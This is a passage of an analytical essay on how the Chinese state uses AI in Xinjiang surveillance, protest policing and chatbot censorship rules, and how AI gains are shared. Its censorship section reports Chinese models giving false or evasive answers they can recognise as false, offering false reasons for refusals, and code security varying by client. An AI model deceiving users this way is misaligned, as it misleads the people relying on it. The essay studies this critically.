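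A Politburo session that named superintelligence as a national goal would show that leaders want it, especially if Xi put one body in charge and told ministries to supply that body with chips and electricity. The session would not show what leaders wanted superintelligence for. The instructions to the security ministries would reveal more about that, but the party might never publish them.

Some internal party orders leak. In 2013 journalists obtained a confidential directive, known as Document No. 9, in which the party's central office told officials to resist constitutional democracy, independent journalism and civil society. It described all three as Western ideas that threatened the party's rule. A similar directive on AI could confirm the worst fears of oppression if it told police to rate every citizen's loyalty from private messages, or weaken those fears if it showed leaders privately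 forbidding such a system.

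## How the Chinese state already uses AI in policing and surveillance

Police in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, already have a computer system that sorts people by how much the state trusts them. The region has about 26 million residents, about 45% of whom are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language. Nearly 200 people died in riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and attackers bombed a market there in 2014. The government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. From late 2016 officials locked up huge numbers of people, using the system to help choose whom to detain.

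### What the police app looked for

The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and devices that detect nearby phones, and links the data to people's identity numbers. Officials use a phone app to add information and receive orders to investigate people. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what the app told officers to look for, but not what the system held on any real person, because the researchers had no password and could not reach the central database.

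Officers in Xinjiang had to record details as small as a person's height and blood type. The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention. Some of them, such as people who know how to make explosives, might interest police anywhere. The list also included people who seldom used their front door, people who had given up their smartphones, households that used an abnormal amount of electricity, and anyone who had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Another type was a person who, for no apparent reason, was unwilling to "enjoy policies that benefit the people", meaning someone who turned down the party's help.

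The app also had questions about 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get round censorship. People could also come under suspicion because of someone else, for example a relative with a new phone number or links abroad.

Very little of this needed advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to follow simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Cameras with facial recognition supplied some of the data, but people did most of the work. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 officials to visit residents, and one official wrote that the work left colleagues' eyes "so tired and reddened". The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which let their superiors monitor them.

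The party wanted this information badly enough to have people collect it by hand, at great expense, which supports the pessimists in one respect. A language model could now read what is on the phones and write the reports, so officials would have much less reason to limit the system to one region.

### What happened to the people it picked out

The system produced lists, and officials decided what to do with the people on them. Some could no longer leave their home district or enter public places. Others went to prison, or to camps that the government called vocational training centres. A leaked IJOP bulletin shows that in one week in June 2017, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to the camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. Estimates of the total number of people in the camps ran as high as a million.

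A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. She said he told them that new phones came with it in the country where he lived. They asked for a receipt, which she sent, and the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

The UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) published an assessment of Xinjiang in August 2022, after asking for access to the region since 2018. It relied heavily on Chinese laws, court decisions and official statistics, and used leaked documents only when other evidence supported them. It also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. It concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

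People who have left Xinjiang are not a random sample of those who lived there. OHCHR found their accounts credible but said it could not establish the exact extent of torture and sexual violence in the camps. The interviews also show how much surveillance took place without computers. By the government's count, 1.1 million officials had "paired up" with 1.6 million local people, often staying in their homes. A mother whose husband was in a camp said officials ate with the family and were present even when she helped her children with their homework.

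### Beijing's reply

China's mission to the UN published a long rebuttal alongside the assessment. It rejected every accusation, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. Its spokesman called the assessment "a farce" planned by the United States and other Western countries, and said Xinjiang had been free of terrorism for more than five years (RTHK, *China dismisses UN's report on Xinjiang as 'lies'*, 2022). Another Chinese spokesperson accused the UN office of helping the West contain developing countries (Zhang, *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'*, 2022).

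The attacks before 2017 were real, and the campaign may have helped to stop them. But Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours the app looked for had no clear connection with terrorism or extremism. The reply also does not refute the UN's main evidence, because much of that evidence came from the government's own laws and documents.

Beijing has a better case on living standards. OHCHR cites official figures showing that 2.3 million people in Xinjiang rose out of poverty between 2014 and 2018, and that the region's economy grew by 7% in 2021. If these figures are roughly right, many families in Xinjiang grew richer during the years of mass detention.

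### What has changed in Xinjiang since

By 2021 many of the checkpoints and police stations in Xinjiang had gone, though Uyghurs still found it nearly impossible to get passports, Taipei Times (2021) reported. A visitor to Kashgar, writing in Fair Observer, saw no checkpoints and called foreign accounts of them outdated or "grossly inflated". More recently, officials have returned some passports but kept tight control over who may travel, according to Sarawak Tribune's *Uyghurs allowed travel under strict watch*.

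Alison Killing, who has reported on Xinjiang for the Financial Times, told WBUR (2026) in June that the camps have mostly closed, but the prisons and detention centres remain open and the surveillance of Uyghurs has grown. OHCHR had already noted in 2022 that the courts were sending more people to prison, and for longer. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), published in August, still describes the treatment of Uyghurs as crimes against humanity.

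There are at least two possible explanations for closing the camps. Better surveillance may have made them unnecessary, since it costs less to watch people at home than to feed and guard them. Foreign criticism may also have contributed. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists that published some of the leaked files, cites academic research finding that journalists, campaigners and scholars had pushed Beijing into dismantling parts of the system. This is encouraging for now, because it means the party responds to shame or the threat of sanctions, but a party with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from either.

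### Whether AI reduces protest

Xinjiang is the extreme case, and most of China has never had anything like its camps. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local unrest across China leads police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies had bought from facial-recognition companies.

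Simply comparing protests in places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The places with the most AI might also have the most protests even if the AI worked well.

The economists first tracked unrest and police purchases of AI each quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

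Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both, so the economists used the weather. On a day when people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while a crowd gathers in another. The storm has nothing to do with either city's politics or police budget. If the city where the crowd gathered then buys more AI, the protest is the likely reason.

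Purchases rose after unrest that the weather helped to explain. The main estimate was about 0.38, larger than in the simpler comparison. The method involves some random choices, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median result was 0.24, so 0.38 is probably high.

To learn whether the AI worked, they looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest in places with different amounts of police AI. Their equation, leaving out the controls, was

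unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the stock of AI that local police had already bought, and "weather" is how favourable conditions were to unrest. If AI helps police prevent protest, β₃ should be negative, because good protest weather would then increase protest less where police had more AI. The economists estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. A one-unit improvement in the weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69 units, about a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger.

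Police who bought both AI and high-resolution cameras at least halved the effect of the weather, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. That would be expected if facial recognition caused the reduction, because without AI somebody has to watch the footage.

Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools did not weaken the link between weather and unrest, which suggests the result is not simply due to better government in places that buy AI. Earlier unrest did not weaken the link either, so the result probably does not come from police cracking down harder, by other means, in places that had already seen protests.

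The result is good but not overwhelming evidence. The basic estimate of β₃ just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but reaches it once the economists allow for differences in population. Their count of unrest depends on news reports, which police might also suppress. They found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event, which makes suppressed reporting less likely to explain the whole result. They do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

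Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the best direct evidence that AI can replace enforcers, although so far it has replaced only some of them. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including software for ordinary businesses. In facial recognition, at least, the party's spending on repression also helped innovation, so it did not have to choose between the two.

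### Language models in police stations, courts and prisons

Police can use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd, and language models to interpret what those people wrote to each other beforehand. In *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examine the newest systems. They describe AI at every stage of criminal justice, from surveillance through the courts to prison. Some of the tools are meant to predict demonstrations, and others to monitor prisoners' moods.

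The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, supported the research (*HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). A larger difficulty is that a system's description shows what its buyers want, but seldom how well it works. The OECD's incident monitor classified a press article about AI that tracks users and helps recommend criminal sentences as background, because the article described a general pattern rather than a particular incident (*China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights*, 2025).

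Predicting dissent is also hard because dissenters are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of ten million are planning a protest, and that a model classifies each resident correctly 99% of the time. It would identify 990 of the planners, but it would also wrongly flag about 100,000 other people. Such a model would be almost useless to a police force that had to prove its cases in court. But the officials who filled the camps in Xinjiang accepted errors on that scale, so a model's inaccuracy protects people only where the state tries to avoid detaining the innocent.

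The use of AI in courts is easier to defend, because a faster court could greatly help someone waiting for unpaid wages. Chinese judges handle tens of millions of cases a year, most of them ordinary disputes over debts, contracts and divorces. The Supreme People's Court ruled in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using a language model to help judges sort through files and draft documents.

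The same tools are more worrying in criminal cases, because Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants and the party directs the courts. A model that recommends sentences by comparing a case with earlier ones would probably make burglars' sentences more consistent. It would probably also make sentences for "inciting subversion" more consistent, because the earlier cases it learned from would include hardly any acquittals.

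American AI companies have seen a little of what some people in the security services want from AI. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Earlier that year, the company had banned users who wanted help with a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests. In February 2026, it reported that the user of an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement had asked for help editing reports on covert operations against the party's critics.

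These cases are a small and unusual sample. ChatGPT is not available in China, so these users got around the restrictions when they could have used a Chinese model. A proposal may also come from a salesman hoping to interest the police. But salesmen have some idea of what their customers want, and the person who drafted the proposal about Uyghurs evidently thought it would appeal to the police.

### Social credit and other exaggerations

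China's "social credit system", which the State Council set out in a plan in 2014, is a loose collection of databases and blacklists. Much of it concerns companies that break food safety, tax or environmental rules. Many people outside China believe that the government uses AI to give every citizen a score and punishes those who score badly, but no such national score exists.

The best-known blacklist names people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. People on the list are barred from buying plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Enforcing the ban requires a list of names and hardly any AI, but it can still hurt critics of the government. The investigative journalist Liu Hu, for example, could not book flights after he lost a defamation case.

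Some towns did give residents social credit scores. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points, added points for volunteering and deducted them for offences such as bad driving. Officials kept many of the records by hand, and the scores mostly brought small rewards. The central government later told local authorities not to create punishments without a basis in law. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users, and 80% approved of social credit systems. Some may have been wary of expressing disapproval, but it is also easy to support a scheme aimed at fraudsters and people who don't repay debts they can afford to repay.

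Social credit is therefore poor evidence for the pessimists. It also shows how badly connected Chinese databases can be. The Xinjiang app has the same weakness. When someone's phone and identity card disappeared from the system, an officer had to find out whether the person had left the region. Human Rights Watch points out that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China would presumably have had that information.

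Companies have an interest in exaggerating what their products do, and so do the officials who bought them. Xinjiang's authorities claimed to be targeting terrorists "with precision" while their system was flagging people for their electricity use. Foreign campaigners who take such claims at face value spread the exaggeration.

Much of the technology also serves purposes that most people would support. Beraja and colleagues note that governments in China use AI to reduce crime, control traffic and monitor pollution. In their study, "public security" purchases include everything that local police bought from facial-recognition companies, so some were surely for catching thieves. Chinese police have also used facial recognition to find children abducted decades earlier.

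Police can use the same equipment for ordinary policing and for political repression. In 2018 a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, about as many as live in the whole province. Police could use such a system to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a vigil, and they do not have to choose between these uses when they buy it.

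In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou showed how easily a public health system can be turned against protesters. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. Officials turned the covid health codes of 1,317 depositors red, as if they were infectious, which stopped them from moving around. After an outcry online, the authorities punished five officials. The case supports both sides of the question. Officials used a system built to save lives to stop a protest within two and a half years of the first covid cases, but public anger and higher officials then ended the misuse. The outcry was possible because the depositors could still tell people what had happened.

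### What would count against the pessimists

The evidence is strongest on how the party's security services habitually behave. They adopt new tools early, use them against peaceful people as well as criminals, and face no independent court that could stop them. It would be surprising if they didn't use powerful AI for surveillance in its first few years, and we can predict this without a theory of the party's deeper aims.

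Those aims are much harder to infer from policing. Officials in Xinjiang had only crude information, and their leaders feared both bombings and separatism. They may have detained so many harmless people because they could not tell who was dangerous. If so, better AI would let the party leave most Uyghurs in peace. But the authorities also restricted prayer, beards and teaching in the Uyghur language, even though they already knew enough to tell that most people who pray are not terrorists. These restrictions look more like an attempt to change Uyghurs' identity than to find bombers, although party leaders might reply that a separate identity itself threatens national unity.

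Xinjiang is a test of these explanations because surveillance there has improved and the attacks have stopped. If the authorities resorted to mass detention because they had poor information, they should by now be releasing people who received long sentences for praying or having relatives abroad, returning passports without conditions, and removing the categories unrelated to violence. A large release of these prisoners, confirmed by their families, would be strong evidence against the pessimists. So far the authorities have closed most of the camps and returned some passports, but they have kept the prisons and extended the surveillance. This is at least as consistent with a party that wants the same control at a lower cost as with one that has become less afraid.

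Outside Xinjiang, it matters why protests become rarer when police buy AI. Police who spot discontent over unpaid wages early could ask an official to get the workers paid, or they could visit the organisers at home to intimidate them. Beraja and colleagues measured the fall in unrest, but either response could produce it. If researchers used their method on wage claims or land disputes, and found that people in places with more police AI were more likely to get what they were owed, that would be the best evidence yet for the optimistic view.

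## What Chinese AI models are required to say and not to say

The police keep much of their use of AI secret, but the government publishes its rules on what AI may tell the public. These rules are the nearest thing to a written statement of the values the party wants in AI. Companies have had to build them into products that anyone can put questions to, so outsiders can check how the rules work in practice.

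### How a chatbot gets approved

Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few people would object to most of these values, but they are too general to give an engineer much guidance. The article is more specific about what AI must not do, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability.

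A stricter early draft would have put every model through a government review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final rules cover only services for the public in China, and companies must take effective measures but need not succeed every time. The rules kept compulsory registration, which 611 services and 306 apps had completed by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

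Companies can consult a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), to find out what they must do to pass. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, and most of its numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference". But one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so ignoring it would be risky.

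The developer first samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", then filters what remains. After training the model, the developer tests it with three banks of questions, which it updates every month.

| Bank of questions | Minimum size | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
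| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% of a sample |

The developer also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and sets rules for suspending users who keep typing forbidden things.

Most of the 31 risks have little to do with the party. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and others include breaches of privacy, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical information. European regulators worry about the same things. The first eight risks, however, are classed as violations of core socialist values. They begin with subversion of state power and include separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. None of the eight covers answers hostile to democracy or freedom, although both are on the official list of values.

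The third bank has to include questions about China's system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The model has to answer these questions without harming the national image. The standard doesn't require developers to make a model lie, but when the honest answer is unflattering, they can either risk failing the test or train the model to give a more flattering answer.

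*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, cites the Cyberspace Administration's own account of a 2025 enforcement campaign. The agency said that during the campaign, the AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and another, 360, got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

### What audits have found

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody,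 as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Decades of censorship have thinned out Chinese training data, and that, rather than the rules, might have caused the refusals. Pan and Xu doubt that this explains everything. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin made a much larger difference than the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just more likely to refuse or less capable in general. The study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and most of the models it tested date from 2023.

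The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for falsehoods rather than refusals, and reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The rates were low. One DeepSeek model's were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

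CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But it has also published results more favorable to Chinese companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot seems to have been thinking mainly of readers in China.

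*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models responded to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. For example, Moonshot's Kimi drew up a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels instead when the request was set in China.

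The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organise people, but only 33% of requests to help express an opinion. Even when the purpose of organising was to support the government, they refused 54% of requests. An earlier study of Chinese social media found that censors likewise left up a lot of harsh criticism but deleted posts that might bring a crowd together. The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised a government, although most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify requests.

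Tests of the newest models give mixed results. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The model discussed Donald Trump in detail but avoided evaluating Xi or the party. It also would not explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing. But *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and pointed to United Nations documentation.

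HRIC reported only a handful of questions. Ozerov used hundreds, but counted any answer that agreed with an official position as leaning towards China, even when the position was true. Together, the two tests suggest that companies still have some choice about how strictly to censor, at least when users write in English.

### One question about free speech

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so readers can compare the two. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that a user in Mexico had asked DeepSeek's app whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app first showed the model's reasoning, which mentioned the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong, the persecution of human rights lawyers and the censorship of discussion about the camps in Xinjiang, and included a reminder to avoid biased language. The model then began an answer that described the Chinese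 state as the main threat to free speech in the country. Partway through, all the text vanished, and the app displayed an apology for not knowing how to approach such questions yet and an offer to talk about maths, coding or logic.

The model's answer had been fairly frank, and a separate filter seems to have removed it. Popular Chinese chatbots apply such filters to users' messages, the model's answers and web search results. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer avoids these filters, but not whatever the developer trained into the model.

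In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara measured how often DeepSeek-R1's answers left out content that appeared in its reasoning. They collected 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. The model returned an error message or a blank for only 12 topics. For another 72, or about 11%, its reasoning contained key words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021.

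Counting words is a crude method, since an answer can discuss a topic without using its key words, or use them and still be evasive. Even so, evasive answers in this study were six times as common as outright failures to respond, so a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the censorship.

### Whether refusing is the same as deceiving

A plain refusal deceives no one, and someone who learns that a chatbot won't discuss 1989 at least knows there is something to look for. DeepSeek's offer to talk about maths was slightly dishonest because it gave a false reason for the refusal. Changing the subject without admitting it is worse. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models did this, or gave heavily qualified answers, in 23% of their political responses in Chinese but only 2% of those in English.

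A false answer is deceptive only if the model had the correct information. The model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist may have had no information about him, since weak models often invent biographies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides better evidence of deception, from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When the researchers asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, one model answered that the government had "always been committed to protecting and promoting" them. Yet Qwen3 occasionally gave truthful answers about the Uyghurs, so it had the information. The models also picked out their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers asked them to judge those answers.

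These models gave readers false statements that the models themselves could identify as false, whether or not that counts as lying. The study doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong.

Refusing to answer is different from deceiving, but the Chinese rules give companies a reason to replace refusals with deception. A developer who wanted an honest model that obeyed the law would have it refuse openly whenever the truth was forbidden. The standard's 5% limit on refusals makes that difficult for questions about China's system and history.

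Deception about Xinjiang would matter more if it made a model more likely to deceive people about other things. Nobody has shown that it does, though there are hints. Casademunt and colleagues found that training Qwen3 to be honest about unrelated subjects also made it more truthful about censored ones, so dishonesty may spread between subjects too. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, wrote code whose security varied with the client named in its instructions. But Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model, and nobody had replicated its result by the start of November, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

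Developers everywhere train models to withhold some things, such as instructions for making nerve gas. This has not obviously made the models dishonest, but they usually refuse openly. A developer who rewards a model for sounding sincere while it says something false is teaching it to deceive, which would be more dangerous in a powerful AI than open refusal.

### How much the limits matter

Defenders of Chinese models can fairly say that most people ask about homework, code or their health. A doctor or a farmer in a poor province might gain almost as much from a censored model as from an uncensored one. The standard also protects these users by requiring models to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or obviously an attempt to produce illegal content.

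But the limits are tightest on the questions people would need to ask to hold the government to account, and users can't always tell what the limits are. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao.

Another defence is that every developer shapes its models. American models have this problem too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, they refused 23% of the political requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. HRIC cites a test of ten leading models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Those models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving repressive countries and 14% of those involving freer ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers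 friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Through its control of the press, the party may already influence some foreign models, even though it has no authority over the companies that make them. *State media control influences large language models* describes an experiment in which further training on Chinese state media made an open model more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

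Other governments also try to shape AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying models with what he considered "woke" bias. But that order covers only what the government buys, and an American company can still sell the public a model that condemns the president. The Chinese government's rules protect the government itself from criticism, and they bar companies from offering the public a model that incites people against the party.

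The third defence is that anyone can retrain an openly released model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. DeepSeek V4 Flash's answer had been that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. CTGT trained a new model on V4 Flash's output, and the new model's answer was that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Another company has released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed.

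Retraining may not always work so well. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and earlier research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 passed its censorship on to models trained from it. Even where retraining works, it mostly helps people outside China, since a company there would still have to register the retrained model before offering it to the public. Retraining also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. If the party thought a powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage, it would be unlikely to let anyone download the model.

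### Whether the party wants silence or belief

The rules could serve a party that wants only to prevent public opposition, or one that wants people to believe what it tells them. Several features fit the more limited aim. Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people have to register, and an organisation can use an uncensored model for its own work. The exemption helps the party too, because officials who want to know why a factory town is angry need uncensored answers. The models also tend not to help organise even a rally in support of the government, which suggests that the party worries more about crowds than about opinions, though some of this may be the companies being too cautious.

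Other features of the standard make sense only if the party cares about what people believe. It could prevent protests without making chatbots answer questions about heroic martyrs. Under the standard, developers should also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", in keeping with Xi's call at the November 2025 Politburo session for stronger mainstream values online. The rules also cover conversations that are barely public, since a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, while a social media post can reach a million people. Chinese search engines already limited what people could find out in private, but a chatbot can also explain, persuade and reply to objections.

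The party probably wants both to control what people believe and to prevent organised opposition, and gives priority to preventing opposition. It doesn't have to choose between these aims with today's tools, but it might with powerful AI. If surveillance could catch every attempt to organise, the party could allow honest answers to private questions, because people who learned the truth could do little to act on it together. If regulators began to let chatbots discuss 1989 with individual adults while still blocking calls to gather, that would be good evidence for the more limited aim of preventing opposition. If they extended the content rules to models that companies use internally, that would suggest they care about belief for its own sake.

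A party that wanted people to believe its claims could use AI companions of the kind Amodei describes, but it would find it harder to keep the AI itself ignorant as AI improved. Today a developer can keep a subject out of the training data and hope the model never learns about it. A much more capable AI could work out a good deal from the gaps, such as a leader who disappears from the official record in 1989. Developers would have to rely less on filtering and more on training the AI to hide what it had worked out. The party's leaders would depend on the same AI for their own information, and would have to trust that it hid things only from the public.

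## Who benefits from AI under party policy

Optimists expect the party to share what powerful AI produces, either because it is communist or because it needs to show results. Nobody can test that directly yet, but the party is already putting AI into public services and deciding who pays when machines replace workers. It also has a long record of dividing the gains from earlier economic growth.

### What AI Plus has delivered

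In August 2025, the State Council set its targets for AI Plus in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Axios described the 90% as a share of the economy, but it covers things like AI-equipped phones, cars and home appliances, so the country could get much of the way there by buying new phones. The State Council also wants "all people to share in the benefits" through health assistants, virtual teachers and help with elder care, but it set no numerical targets for those aims.

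People in China have taken up AI quickly. More than 700 million, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). By August, AI was helping general practitioners make decisions in about 920 counties and urban districts, roughly a third of the national total, according to health commission figures in 第一财经's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026). Ant Group's health app, which combines AI with human doctors, had served more than 5 million residents by mid-August, according to Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026).

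These figures are counts of places and users, not of people whose health improved. Xinhua comes closer to showing a health benefit with an example from Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, where AI picked out high-risk residents for cancer screening. The city's health commission found much higher rates of liver and lung cancer among them than in the general population. But any sensible way of choosing high-risk people would find higher rates, including a paper questionnaire about smoking. To show that the AI helped, the city would have to compare it with the older method.

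Results in education are even harder to judge. The government's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, translated by CSET, describes a new form of "smart education" that officials hope to create. Beijing's schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025. It will take much longer to find out whether AI helps village children catch up with city children.

The clinics are some evidence for the optimists' view, but they are weak evidence about powerful AI because clinics can improve without the party or anyone influential in it giving anything up. Protecting workers' jobs is a harder test because it costs employers money and may slow the AI adoption that the government wants.

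### When AI takes someone's job

In November 2022 a man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou to check the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about US$3,600) a month. Language models later took over his work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, and when he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company then lost in a district court and again on appeal, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

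Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, explains that under Beijing's guidance, the change must be one that neither side could have foreseen and that falls outside the employer's normal business risks. A change in the law that halts production would qualify. The Hangzhou appeal court ruled that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

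Arbitrators and judges in other cities have made similar decisions. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, describes a Beijing case in which an arbitration panel sided with an employee who had collected map data by hand from 2009 until the company automated the work in early 2024. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not make its employee bear the risk. In Guangzhou, a company paid a graphic designer 41,000 yuan when it dismissed him after AI took over his work, and judges ordered it to pay another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

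The rulings make it more expensive to replace a worker but do not prevent it. An employer who dismisses someone unlawfully normally owes double the usual severance. Double the Hangzhou company's offer would be about two years of Zhou's salary, which a firm would soon recover if AI did his job for almost nothing. The rulings also do not bind courts elsewhere. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity "or, frankly, the interest" to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Nor do the rulings help people who have no job to lose, and nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026.

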